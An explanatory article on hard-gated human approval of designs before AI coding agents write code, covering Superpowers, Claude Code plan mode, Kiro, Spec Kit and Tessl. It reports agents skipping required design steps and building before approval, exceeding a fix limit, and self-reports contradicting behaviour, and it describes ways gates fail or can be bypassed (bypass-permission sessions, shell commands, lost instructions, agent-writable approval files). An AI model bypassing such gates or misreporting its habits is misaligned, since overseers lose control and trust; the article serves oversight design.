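# Hard-gated human approval of designs before AI coding agents write code

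## What is a design approval gate?

A design approval gate is a step in AI-assisted programming where a coding agent proposes what it will build and may not write any code until a person approves the proposal. Some teams apply the gate to every change, from a one-line settings edit to a new product. The practice spread in 2025 and 2026, when agents could already turn a one-sentence request into a working program and often did so before anyone had agreed on what the request meant.

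### Agents, harnesses and skills

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions it requests. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses. To read a file, the model writes a structured request known as a tool call, and the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model reads next. The model also requests edits and commands through tool calls, so the harness can carry out a change, block it, or ask the user first.

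People steer agents mostly with written instructions. A skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads when it does a particular kind of work. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Superpowers*, reprinted one for debugging. The header gives the skill's name and when to use it, and the body contains instructions to trace a fault back to its original trigger and fix it there, with a flow diagram of the steps. Such instructions have an effect only if the model reads and follows them.

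The gate involves two kinds of document, a design and an implementation plan. A design sets out what the agent will build and how, in anything from two sentences of chat to a long file. Many toolmakers call a written design a spec, though in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Birgitta Böckeler (2025) found no general definition of that word and defined it herself as a structured text in natural language that describes how the software should behave and guides the agent. An implementation plan is narrower and lists, in order, the files, changes and tests needed to carry out the design. The sample plan in Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* is for a page where customers look up the status of a claim. It lists three files, puts the server's part before the panel that depends on it, includes a warning that an existing system accepts only 50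 requests a second, and names the test that will cover the four states a claim can be in.

### One session, from request to code

The best-known design approval gate is in Superpowers, a free collection of skills by the programmer Jesse Vincent. UT Austin's *Superpowers*, a set of course slides from August 2026, shows what the gate is for with a small request to add retries with exponential backoff to `client.py`. A retry resends a failed request to a server, and exponential backoff lengthens the wait after each failure.

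The request leaves four questions open. Which failures are temporary enough to justify another attempt? Should the program give up after a certain number of tries, after a certain time, or at whichever comes first? Which requests are safe to send twice if the first reply never arrived? What would a test have to observe to prove that the feature is missing? The third question is dangerous because a server may have processed a payment even though its reply was lost, so sending the request again could charge the person twice. An agent that starts with code answers all four questions anyway, and the person learns the answers by reading the code or seeing its effects.

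With the gate in place, the agent first reads the existing code, then asks its questions one at a time and proposes two or three approaches with their trade-offs. Next, it presents a design. *Superpowers*, the project's own guide by Vincent and colleagues, calls for presenting it in pieces "short enough to actually read and digest". For the retries, a few sentences might be enough: the code repeats only requests that are safe to repeat, gives up after three attempts, and treats a timeout as temporary and a rejected password as final.

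At a design approval gate, the agent stops before writing code so that a person can approve the design, correct it or drop the idea. If the person corrects it, the agent revises the design and asks again.

Once the person has approved the design, the agent saves it to a file, sets up a separate working copy of the project and writes the implementation plan. The plan has to make sense to a reader who never saw the conversation, because a fresh agent may carry out each task. In one task, paraphrased from the slides, the agent writes a test that a POST request (the type that usually creates something on the server) goes out only once. It runs the test and sees it fail with three calls instead of one, adds the smallest check that prevents the repeated calls, and runs the test again. The person says "go" before this work starts, and the agent may then work alone for a couple of hours. Other agents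 compare the code with the design and look for defects, and the person then decides whether to merge the result into the main codebase.

### Three places where a person can review

Design approval is easy to confuse with two other checks that can occur in the same session.

While an agent works, the harness may hold a single edit or command until a person approves it. This permission prompt can stop a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong directory or sending private data elsewhere, but it is a poor way to catch a wrong design. Someone approving an edit to line 44 of `client.py` sees a few plausible lines, and the decision to retry every failed request, including payments, may not be visible in any one of them.

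A reviewer of finished code reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and can find problems that nobody could have found in the design: bugs, weak tests, and drift, meaning differences between the approved design and the code. The reviewer can also discover that the whole approach was wrong, but by then, as Anthropic puts it, "rework is slow". Before any code exists, changing the approach only requires editing a document. Automated tests do not remove the problem. According to the UT Austin slides, "A green suite cannot prove that the wrong feature is the right feature." An agent that misunderstood the request will write tests for its misunderstanding.

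A design gate is the point where catching a wrong aim or a missing requirement takes the least effort, but it does not protect against careless implementation of the right design. Teams can require approval of the design, of individual actions, or of both. In Claude Code's auto mode, the engineer approves a plan and the agent then makes its edits without a prompt for each. Anthropic recommends this for routine work that existing tests cover, and has reviewers compare the eventual diff with the approved plan. A team can also rely on permission prompts alone, in which case a person may approve many individual actions without having seen a design.

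### Two senses of "hard"

People call a gate "hard" when its rule is worded without exceptions, when software blocks edits before approval, or both.

The Superpowers gate is hard in its wording. A block labelled HARD-GATE in the skill file *brainstorming* forbids the agent to "write any code, scaffold any project, or take any implementation action" until it has presented a design and the user has approved it. (To scaffold a project is to generate its starter files.) The rule applies to every project "regardless of perceived simplicity". Earlier versions of the skill described good practice but did not forbid the agent to proceed without approval.

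All of this is still text, so the HARD-GATE block does not make the harness refuse an edit that the model requests too early. The gate is instruction-enforced, meaning it works only as long as the model follows the instructions.

Plan mode, by contrast, is a setting in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the agent cannot edit files until the engineer accepts that plan, so the software enforces the gate. But engineers can leave plan mode off, so it does not guarantee that every change waits for approval.

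*Spec Before Code*, from the company Tessl, opens with "Never begin implementation without an approved spec" but then exempts typo fixes, formatting and emergency repairs. The rule is softer than the Superpowers wording and depends just as much on the model following it.

A gate written as text is easier to use across harnesses, because a software block has to be built into each one separately. Vincent and colleagues list eleven harnesses in which people can install Superpowers. But the February 2026 release of Superpowers included an instruction never to enter Claude Code's plan mode, on the grounds that the collection's own skills replace it with something more structured. A session that follows this instruction gives up plan mode's software block and relies on a stricter written instruction instead.

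### From design review to the hard gate

Software teams reviewed designs long before they had agents. In Michael Fagan's inspection method, which IBM published in 1976, colleagues examined a program's design before anyone coded it, and many companies still circulate design documents for comment. Smaller decisions tended to go unreviewed. Anthropic describes a traditional routine in which an engineer reads the design and starts writing, and the choice of files and tests stays in the engineer's head or in a comment on a ticket. With a plan mode, the agent writes out those choices before it acts.

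In the summer of 2025, toolmakers began promoting a longer version of the same idea under the name spec-driven development. Böckeler tried three of the tools and still had questions about using them on real codebases. She distinguished three levels of spec-driven development. A team may write a spec before the code and use it for the task at hand, keep the spec afterwards to maintain the feature, or treat the spec as the source and never edit the code by hand. Every tool she found did at least the first. The first level is enough for a gate, which only requires that a design exist before the code.

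Amazon Web Services released a preview of Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, on July 14, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro*, 2025). In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh demonstrate the editor on an online craft shop by typing "Add a review system for products". Kiro expanded the request into separate requirements for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews.

The process has three phases, each of which produces a document. Requirements take the form "WHEN [event], THE SYSTEM SHALL [response]". In a sample from Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, a user who registers with an email address already on file must get an error message. The design document covers architecture, data models, error handling and testing, and the task list breaks the work into steps. The person confirms the requirements before Kiro generates the design, confirms the design before Kiro generates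 the tasks, and then starts the implementation. For projects with fixed technical limits, Kiro's *Feature Specs* describes a variant that begins with the design and derives the requirements from it.

Kiro has since made most of these stops optional. In May 2026, Sharma conceded in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* that approval at every step "can feel like more process than the problem requires" and announced a faster mode. In the current version of that mode, Kiro's *Quick Spec*, the agent asks its questions at the start and then writes all three documents in one pass. The person arrives at the task list and can start the build with or without reading the documents first.

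GitHub released Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that adds commands to existing agents, on September 2, 2025. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) lays out four phases:

- Specify: the agent writes up what the software should do and why, without technical choices.
- Plan: the person supplies the technologies and constraints, and the agent produces a technical plan.
- Tasks: the agent divides the plan into pieces small enough to build and test one at a time.
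- Implement: the agent builds them, and the person reviews each change.

The person is supposed to check the result of every phase before moving on. Each phase starts with a command that the person types, which gives the agent a natural stopping point, but the person can type the next command without reading the last document. Later versions added something closer to a gate. The full path in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* has nine steps, and the implementation command checks the project's checklists. If any item is unticked, the command prompts the user to confirm before it proceeds, but it doesn't block them from continuing. A human reviewer is responsible for ticking the custom checklists, while the agent checks its own work on the built-in one, which is maintained by the commands that write and clarify the spec.

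Tessl's Framework followed on September 16, 2025, as a closed beta. In *How Tessl's Products Pioneer Spec-Driven Development*, Podjarny (2025) described agents that write a plan before any big change, capture the intended behaviour in specs, and link the specs to tests. Users could review and edit the plan before the agent carried it out, but they did not have to approve it. Tessl's *CLI Changelog* shows that by late November the company had rebuilt its tool without the Framework and paused the Framework's development. Tessl now offers the *Spec-Driven Development Tile* instead, a set of instructions, containing no code, that takes the agent through gathering requirements, approval, implementation and review. Its approval step is stricter than the Framework's because the agent has to wait for an explicit yes, and neither silence nor "just do it" from someone who has not reviewed the spec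 counts as one.

Vincent released his *Superpowers* collection on October 9, 2025 (Vincent, 2025). At first it also included a system for loading skills into Claude Code. Anthropic shipped an official version a couple of weeks later, as Vincent recalls in Heavybit's *Managing AI Coding Agents with Jesse Vincent*, and the working method is the part of the collection that remained. By August 2026 the project had about 271,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

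The October release advised the agent to produce a design before writing code but did not require it. The hard gate came on February 12, 2026, after Vincent watched the agent skip the design steps for a simple to-do list application. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the changes and wrote the release post at Vincent's request. According to the post, the rule applies even to a to-do list, a single function or a configuration change. The design for a small job can be very short, but the agent must still produce one and wait for the user's approval.

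## Why do coding agents skip design, and what makes them stop?

The hard gate in Superpowers came out of a small experiment. After the agent skipped the design steps for a to-do list app, Vincent and Claude Opus 4.6 compared versions of the brainstorming skill to find one the agent would follow.

### The to-do list test

In the release post, Claude describes three copies of the Superpowers plugin, each with a different version of the skill instructions. The pair ran Claude Code with each copy, using the same prompt, which asked for a to-do list app in React. They recorded every tool call so they could compare what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

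With no skill loaded, the agent's first action was to enter Claude Code's plan mode. With the original, advisory skill, it loaded the brainstorming instructions but skipped the whole design process. It immediately loaded a front-end design skill and tried to run `npm create vite`, which generates the starter files for a web project. After the rewrite, the agent loaded the brainstorming skill, turned its checklist into tasks, looked through the project, proposed three approaches with their trade-offs, presented a design and stopped for approval. It never loaded the front-end skill, entered plan mode or tried to generate files.

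On this evidence, the advisory skill was worse than no skill at all, because plan mode would at least have held back edits until the user accepted a plan. But the post describes only the first action of the no-skill session and doesn't give the number of runs, so each result may rest on a single session. The same release also fixed a start-up fault that had kept some of the collection's instructions from loading, which makes it harder to compare the old wording with the new. The successful retest also used a to-do list, which the new text names as an example of a project that needs a design.

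### The agent's own explanation

When Vincent asked why it had skipped the design, Claude pointed to an instruction to present the design in sections of 200 to 300 words. That "felt absurd for a todo list", so it concluded that the whole process was overkill. The explanation is plausible, and the maintainers acted on it. The 4.3.0 release notes of Superpowers (2026) include a change that matches each section's length to that section's complexity.

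But this is a self-report by the model under test. The recorded tool calls can show that the agent skipped the design, but not why, and models are unreliable on such questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (+0.35 against +0.24). A model's account of itself seems to draw mostly on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters also saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of themselves correlated at -0.14 with the human ratings.

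Testing a skill by questioning the model has the same weakness. Claude had suggested checking the new skill by asking the model "what would you do first?", and Vincent objected that this is different from watching what it does. Claude conceded that it gave the correct answer every time it was asked, but went straight to implementation when told to do the work.

When asked about procedure, a language model tends to describe good practice, which it has read about many times. A real request puts it in a different situation, where it has tools, an available front-end skill and a user who has asked for an app. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the difference the response-behavior gap and compares it to people's predictions of their own heroism in a kidnapping. *AgentHabit* (2026) found a wide gap when 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about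 their habits and also carried out everyday tasks. Although the instructions asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour, the models chose "explicit admission" as their usual way of handling their own mistakes in 96.4% of answers, but did it in only 22.9% of the cases observed.

To find out whether its gate works, a team has to give the agent a task and check its tool calls. In *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, Kundel and Chua (2026) treat a skipped step as one of the ordinary faults that any edit to a skill can introduce.

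### Habits from training

The agent's own explanation for skipping design is weak evidence. Another possible explanation is how developers train these models. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agent Skills* that training rewards completing a task, not completing it with a design document, so an agent takes the shortest path to something that looks finished. This is a practitioner's argument that Osmani does not test, but there is experimental evidence that trained routines compete with written instructions.

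Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix bugs in real projects. The standard instructions contained a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers scored each run on the share of planned phases that appeared, the share that came in the right order, and how far the agent kept to phases in the plan. An agent that read the code, patched it and submitted the result scored 0.5 on the first measure, because it had covered two of the four phases. The researchers then tried removing the plan, dropping or adding phases, and changing the order.

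Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading code to patching it. Devstral-small, a smaller coding model, kept writing the reproduction test before the patch even when the plan put it afterwards. GPT-5 mini often skipped that test even though the plan called for it, mainly on the easier bugs. Skipping the test closely resembles the to-do list failure, in which the agent also dropped a preparatory step when the task looked simple.

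Liu and colleagues also suggest that a plan loses influence as a session gets longer and the model's context fills with file contents and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models and made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely. However, a full context can't explain the to-do list result, because the agent went wrong immediately after loading the skill.

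No phase in this study required the agent to wait for a person, and the four models are older or smaller than those many teams now use. Newer models can still start building too early, however. According to the September 2026 notes for Superpowers 6.4.2, which Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, some frontier models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, would sometimes try to build the entire project when they were supposed to be writing the plan.

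### The four parts of the fix

Version 4.3.0 changed the brainstorming skill in four ways, and each has its own supposed mechanism.

The first is the prohibition, which replaced advice the agent could treat as optional. The HARD-GATE block forbids loading an implementation skill as well as writing code. The agent's first mistake in the failed run was loading the front-end skill, so the ban takes effect before there are any files to undo. It lasts until the user approves the design, and this definite endpoint leaves the model less to interpret than advice about how to present a design.

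Superpowers' skill text, *Brainstorming Ideas Into Designs*, next gives a checklist of six items, from exploring the project to moving on to the planning skill. The agent must enter each item as a task and complete the tasks in order. An agent can skip an instruction in prose without leaving a record, but to skip a task it has to leave the task open or falsely mark it as done.

A later failure gives this idea some support. According to the Superpowers notes for version 5.0.1, the skill's prose called for an automated review of the design document, but the checklist and flow diagram left it out, and agents skipped it. After the maintainers added the step to both, an agent in a test session ran the review. Because they changed the checklist and diagram together, it's unclear which change mattered.

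The third part of the fix is the diagram, which shows the brainstorming process as a graph with one exit, the skill for writing implementation plans. When an agent finishes a skill, it has to select a next action, and in the failed run it selected front-end design. The graph and a sentence beside it rule that out. The diagram may not be essential. In June 2026, version 6.1.0 replaced the diagram in another Superpowers skill with equivalent prose to reduce the text that every session loads. The notes contain no report of lower compliance, or of any test for it.

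The last part is a written rebuttal, which came from asking Claude what would have stopped it from skipping the design. The skill quotes the excuse "This Is Too Simple To Need A Design" and counters that unexamined assumptions waste the most work on simple projects. The counterargument is therefore already in the model's context if it starts to justify skipping the design. Osmani's separate collection of skills also pairs common excuses with replies, in tables. The reply to the claim that a task is too simple for a spec is that the spec can be five lines long but can't be left out.

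Vincent's project has tested rebuttals on a different rule, that the agent should write tests before code. For version 6.2.0, the maintainers tried deleting a section of arguments for the rule, then pressed the agent to "just write it, tests after". The agent wrote tests first in 8 of 10 runs with the arguments and 5 of 10 without them, so the maintainers put the arguments back as rows in a table of excuses. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three even if both versions worked equally well. However, according to the release notes as Releasebot reproduces them, runs on both Claude and Codex supported the result.

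No published test measures the effects of the design gate's four parts separately. They were introduced together, so most of the effect may come from the prohibition, the checklist, or the combination. Without such a test, Claude's stated reason for skipping design also remains unconfirmed, because a self-report can suggest a good fix even if it is wrong about the cause.

### What later versions did

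The first figures on design approval come from October and November 2026, after the project rebuilt its brainstorming skill for version 7.0.0. Some users saw the rebuilt skill skip the design document and start building. Version 7.0.1, released eleven days later, requires a design document (a short one for a small change) and forbids building until the user approves it. According to the notes in Releasebot, the agent skipped the document without asking in 24 of 24 runs of one test scenario before the new rule and in 3 of 24 after it.

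Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. But the starting point was a failure in the project's own recent rebuild, so the result doesn't show how often agents skip design without a skill. It also comes from one scenario, in which the new version still failed one time in eight. The count only covers whether the agent wrote the document, and an agent can skip the document and still get approval in chat, or write one and start building too soon.

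Version 7.0.2 followed on November 3 with a more direct measure. The project ran test conversations with three versions of the skill and had the results graded blind to which version had produced each conversation.

| Result in the test conversations | 6.4.2 | 7.0.1 | 7.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started building before approval | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Drew out the reason for the request | 19 of 33 | 28 of 33 | 33 of 33 |
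| Filler questions, in total | 34 | 41 | 23 |

Version 7.0.2 only returned the gate to the reliability of 6.4.2, the version from before the rebuild, though the quality of the conversation improved over 6.4.2. The drop from four early starts in 7.0.1 to none in 7.0.2 could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally reliable, all four early starts would occur in the same version about one time in nine. Early starts may also still happen, since an agent that started early in 9% of conversations would complete 33 conversations without an early start about one time in twenty.

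Blind grading protects against a grader who wants the new version to win, but not against bias in the choice of scenarios, which the maker also selected. In June 2026, *Superpowers 6* (2026) described the maker's test suite as "still relatively young". The project also tends to reuse its original example. Since version 5.1.0, anyone who adds support for another harness has had to show that "Let's make a react todo list" triggers the brainstorming skill. The maintainers used that prompt again in October to check Google's Antigravity, in 12 runs that also included a request for a settings page and a failing test. The agent loaded the right skill before touching code, which is encouraging, but the project has now had months to tune its instructions to this one request.

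Each release also changed several things at once. Version 7.0.2, for example, changed when the agent asks questions, what it asks first and how it presents choices, so the counts reflect all of these changes together.

### Asking or guessing

A design step helps only if the agent uses it to find out what the person wants. The maintainers of Superpowers learned this from a session in which the agent designed an iOS app, never asked about the platform, and built a web app. In a test scenario for version 7.0.2, the spec assigned Ctrl+K to two features. With version 7.0.1, the agent noticed the conflict in all 8 runs but asked only "which one?" With 7.0.2, it presented the options and recommended one in all 8 runs.

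Researchers have begun to study the same choice between asking and guessing. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building whole projects, notes that most earlier work used single functions or fixes to existing software, where a missing detail usually affects one piece of behaviour. When an agent builds a project from scratch, a missing requirement can change the architecture, the public interfaces and the dependencies. A wrong guess therefore affects more of the software, which is a reason for the agent to ask questions before it writes code.

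Much of this research gives little evidence about whether an agent will stop on its own. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems vague, for example by replacing the goal with "process the data" or removing a constraint. Its prompt tells the agent to ask clarifying questions when an instruction is ambiguous and not to guess. *SWE-Clar* (2026) casts the agent as a freelancer with a client and has it inspect the job, the existing code and any attachments in a phase with no implementation, which is close to building a design gate into the experiment. Such benchmarks can show how well an agent asks questions when instructed to, but the agent in the to-do list test didn't ask any even though it was also instructed to.

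Asking more questions is not always better, either. The *SWE-Clar* prompt warns against opening with a generic questionnaire and against asking for facts already established. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect an agent's success, and uses the results to train models to ask for the information that matters. Superpowers has moved in the same direction through trial and error. In version 7.0.2, the agent is supposed to ask only when the answer would change what it builds and isn't already available.

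### Process rules in other projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on whether agents obey standing instructions in ordinary work. The researchers studied context files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which a harness loads at the start of each session to tell the agent how a project works. They turned the instructions into small checking programs and ran these on commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in real projects. They could check 2,053 instructions this way.

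Compliance averaged 59.8% per instruction, but agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. A team with a design gate can therefore predict almost nothing about its own rule from the average, because that rule could easily fall into either group. Compliance also varied by agent, averaging 66.0% for GitHub's Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, though projects that use different agents may also write different kinds of rules.

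Instructions about the development process, such as how to format commits or name branches, had the lowest rate of any sizeable category, at 34.0%. That figure is based on 50 instructions, and its difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least three relevant commits, which left 14. The measurements are generally rough, since 67 of 94 checking programs tested their instruction correctly in a manual check, and the median instruction had only three relevant commits.

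This method mostly can't check whether an agent got approval before coding, because approval in a chat leaves nothing in a commit. The researchers had the same problem with "run the linter", a request to use a tool that looks for suspicious code, because the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. To check a design gate, a team needs the session's record of messages and tool calls, with timestamps for the approval and the first edit.

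*LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains why wording alone can't guarantee that a model follows a rule. A model chooses each action by sampling from probabilities, so a rule in its prompt changes the odds of an action without excluding it. The paper accepts that a capable model will follow a three-step recipe most of the time, and that this is often good enough. Long skills are harder to follow because, beyond a certain point, each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention. This undermines the usual fix of adding a rule after each failure. The paper instead proposes that ordinary software run the fixed steps and call the model only where a step needs judgment, so that a check required before a write no longer depends on the model's compliance.

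## Can the agent get past the gate?

How the user started the session partly determines whether the software block in Claude Code's plan mode holds. Gates made only of text can fail differently, because the text may never reach the model or may drop out of its context halfway through a session, with nothing on the screen to show it.

### The gate as a state machine

A state machine describes a system as a set of states, the actions possible in each, and the events that move the system between them. A design approval gate needs three states.

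| State | What the agent may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Read and search the code, ask questions, write the design document | The agent submits a design |
| Awaiting approval | Answer questions about the design | The person approves it (on to building), asks for changes (back to exploring) or drops the idea |
| Building | Edit files and run commands to carry out the design | The agent finishes, or the person makes a new request (back to exploring) |

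In an instruction-enforced gate, the model keeps track of whether the design has been approved. Suppose the agent has presented its design for the retries in `client.py` and the person replies, "Three attempts sounds right." The model has to decide whether that approves the whole design or only settles one detail. If it wrongly treats the reply as approval, its editing tools still work.

In a software-enforced gate, the harness stores the approval state outside the conversation and checks each requested action against it. A reply in chat doesn't change that state, because the person has to use the harness's own approval control. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking Claude in chat to switch modes doesn't work.

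*Plan Mode*, a chapter from an independent analysis of Claude Code's source, describes how plan mode works in version 2.1.88. The user can enter plan mode with a command, or the model can ask to enter it and the user confirms. The harness saves the previous permission mode, and the agent explores the code and writes its plan to a file. To leave plan mode, the agent calls a tool that opens an approval dialog. If the user refuses, the session stays in plan mode. If the user approves, the harness lifts plan mode's restriction and gives the model the approved plan, marked as edited if the user changed it in the web interface.

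Plan mode and the Superpowers gate differ in the last row of the table. Claude Code leaves plan mode after an approval, and someone has to switch plan mode back on before the next request. The Superpowers rule applies to every new project in the session, so the gate should return automatically if the model still has the rule in its context and follows it.

### Does plan mode block edits?

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* describes what the programmer Armin Ronacher found when he read Claude Code's implementation in December 2025. The agent still had its file tools in plan mode, though he had expected them to become read-only, and it seemed to use the edit tool to write its own plan file. The only enforcement he could find was a prompt that the agent "MUST NOT make any edits" and recurring reminders.

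However, a harness can give the model an edit tool and still refuse every call to it except those for the plan file. According to *Plan Mode*, which covers a version from March 2026 or later, the permission system intercepts writes before they run. Anthropic also documented this block in September 2026, noting that it doesn't apply in sessions where the user can turn off permission checks.

That exception may explain part of the disagreement. Ronacher normally ran Claude Code with permission checks off, and plan mode now has no block in such sessions. Anthropic may also have added the block after he looked, or he may have missed it. It is unclear from the accounts which explanation is right.

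The exception applies whenever the option to bypass checks is available in a session, even if the developer never uses it. If a developer starts with that option and then switches to plan mode, Claude Code won't block edits. Claude still has an instruction to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts runs without a prompt, so the gate is only instruction-enforced.

By November 24, 2026, Anthropic had narrowed the exception to interactive terminal sessions. The block now applies in runs started from a script, in programs built on Claude Code's software development kit, and in VS Code's chat panel, even if the bypass is available there. An organisation's administrators can also disable the bypass for everyone, which is the simplest precaution for a team that relies on plan mode.

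Shell commands can change files too. By default, where Claude Code's auto mode is available, a second model called the classifier reviews most commands during planning and allows or blocks them. The classifier mainly looks for harm, such as leaked data or destroyed work, and its general defaults allow ordinary file operations in the project folder. A team that wants a stricter rule can turn off the classifier for planning, and Claude Code then asks a person about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

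None of this helps if a session never enters plan mode. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start by default in auto mode, where the agent edits project files without asking. The classifier enforces limits that a user states in chat, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but it doesn't check ordinary edits in the project folder, so it can't enforce "write no code until I approve the design". Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although Claude should still ask them when a skill explicitly relies on them.

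A team can make plan mode the default in a project's settings file, but this covers only terminal sessions. The VS Code extension ignores that setting, so each developer has to set the default there separately. Anyone can still leave plan mode with a keystroke, without approving a plan.

In Untether, a Little Bear Apps product for controlling Claude Code from a phone, a setting determines whether a person must approve the agent's plan. Schram's *Plan mode* describes two settings that both start Claude Code in its plan mode. In the first, Claude plans without editing, and the user approves the plan by pressing a button. In the second, called Plan-auto, Claude still writes a plan, but Untether approves it automatically and shows no buttons, so nobody has to look at the plan before the code changes.

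### Faults that nobody notices

A working software block can produce a visible refusal. If a gate is enforced by instructions and their text is missing, there is no such signal, and the agent may carry on without approval.

Superpowers had a fault of this kind before version 4.3.0. The collection depends on a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set event, in this case the start of a session. The hook was supposed to give Claude the instructions for finding and using the other skills, but it was configured to run in the background, and its output never reached the model. The skills were present, Claude Code had registered the hook, and the logs showed no errors. Claude sometimes loaded a skill anyway, which made the system appear to work.

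Vincent and Claude found the fault during the to-do list experiment. They had been testing new wordings for the skills while the instructions meant to send the agent to those skills weren't reaching it. Changing one setting from true to false fixed the fault.

Later versions had similar faults in other harnesses. The notes for version 7.0.2, from November 2026, list start-up problems in six of them, many found by users (Releasebot):

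- On Windows, GitHub's Copilot rejected the start-up command because it was written for a different shell.
- In Muse, on two common versions of Linux, the hook failed and the instructions never loaded.
- In Pi, the instructions disappeared after the first prompt of a session. This also made Anthropic's prompt cache, which saves the cost of processing the same text again, rewrite the whole conversation. One user measured a day of sessions and found such a rewrite at 83% of second prompts.
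- In OpenCode, the model could copy a skill's name in the wrong form, get a "skill not found" error, and go on without the skill.

Before version 7.0.0, the Windows launcher reported success to the harness even when the hook had failed, so a check of the reported status alone would have passed.

A skill can also become hidden from the model when a user installs many others. The model chooses from a list of names and short descriptions, and the harness limits the list's size. *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* describes a collection of 84 skills in which five reached the model without their descriptions, so it had no basis for selecting them. The user found this by accident and confirmed the cause when the fix restored the descriptions. Claude Code writes its warning to a debug log that users have to turn on. *The 2% Ceiling* (2026) describes a more open approach in OpenAI's Codex, which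 warns users that the list is too long and gives the average number of characters cut from each description.

A skill's rules can be lost even after the skill loads correctly. When a session grows too long for the model's context, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Claude Code then restores the skills the agent has used, but only the first 5,000 tokens of each (a token is a word or part of a word) and no more than 25,000 tokens in total. It starts with the most recently used, so five long skills can fill the allowance and leave no room for the others.

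A user discovered this fault in Superpowers when an agent ran 18 rounds of fixes on a single task, even though a skill limited it to five per task. The limit appeared in the file after the point where Claude Code cut it off. In version 7.0.1, the maintainers moved parts of the long skills into separate files that the agent reads when it needs them, and added a test that fails if a main skill file reaches 20,000 bytes.

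The missing rule in that session was a limit on fixes, so the case doesn't show that compression has ever removed the design gate. But an agent normally uses the brainstorming skill at the start of a job, so it is among the oldest skills by the time a long session fills up. If the person then asks for another feature, the gate's text may be gone unless the agent loads the skill again. Anthropic advises skill authors to put the most important instructions near the top, which helps keep those instructions when a skill is shortened but not when the entire skill is dropped.

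Superpowers reduces this risk by sending its start-up instructions again after compression. Its documentation describes this for Pi, and its release notes mention it for the start-up hook. The instructions tell the agent to look for a suitable skill, which gives it another chance to load the gate. Plan mode also uses reminders, which the harness in version 2.1.88 repeated at intervals, with the full text the first, sixth and eleventh times and a single line in between. The block on edits doesn't depend on the model remembering them.

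### What a software block needs

Anthropic recommends a hook instead of a skill for rules that must hold every time. Claude Code can run a hook before every file edit, whether or not the model is following its instructions, so a team could use one to refuse edits until a person has approved the design. A team can also define a hook inside a skill, but that hook takes effect only after the agent invokes the skill, so a gate for the whole project belongs in the harness's settings.

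The block has to cover every way an agent can change files. Besides its edit tool, an agent may have shell commands, connections to outside services, and subagents, which are helper agents it starts for part of a task. In version 2.1.88, the subagent that drafts plans can't edit files, start other agents or leave plan mode.

Even a tool's maker can miss a way around its protections. Claude Code has a related protection that keeps an agent's work in a separate copy of a project. It already covered file edits, and in August Anthropic (2026) announced that it now also stopped shell commands that reached the main copy, including those from subagents. The same update closed a gap that could let part of a command bypass the permission checks.

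Checks for dangerous commands will probably always miss some. Anthropic warns that its check for catastrophic deletions can miss commands and doesn't replace a control in the operating system. The same applies to a design gate. If the operating system gives the agent read-only access to the project until someone approves the design, the harness doesn't have to interpret every command correctly. The agent then needs a separate place to write its plan.

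The agent must also be unable to grant the approval itself. In Claude Code, the agent can request to leave plan mode, but the harness passes that request to the user for approval. A team that builds its own gate must likewise protect the record of approval from the agent. If the hook checks for a file that marks the design as approved, and the agent can write that file, the gate still depends on the agent following instructions.

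Approval doesn't always come from a person, however. When several agents work as a team in version 2.1.88, a member that has to plan sends its plan to the lead agent, which can approve it. A member that chose to plan on its own can start building without any approval. Developers who build Claude Code into their own software can supply a function that answers permission requests, and some requests made in plan mode go to it. Approval from the lead agent or the function isn't human approval unless the request is passed on to a person.

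People can also approve by accident. In the terminal, Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode without approving anything, but it approves the plan when the approval prompt is open. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first.

The harness needs a rule for what happens when nobody is there to answer an approval request. It can wait, refuse, or go ahead, and only the first two preserve the gate. In Claude Code 2.1.302 and later, runs started from a script use manual mode unless the developer chooses another. The harness denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has approved it in advance or supplied a program to answer. Plan mode still blocks code changes in these runs, so an unattended planning run should end with a plan and unchanged code.

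An agent waiting for approval can sit idle overnight over one question. For catastrophic deletions in auto mode, Claude Code uses a compromise that would also suit a design gate. If nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes, the harness denies the command and gives Claude alternative instructions. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further commands of this kind immediately. The agent can then continue with other work without treating silence as approval.

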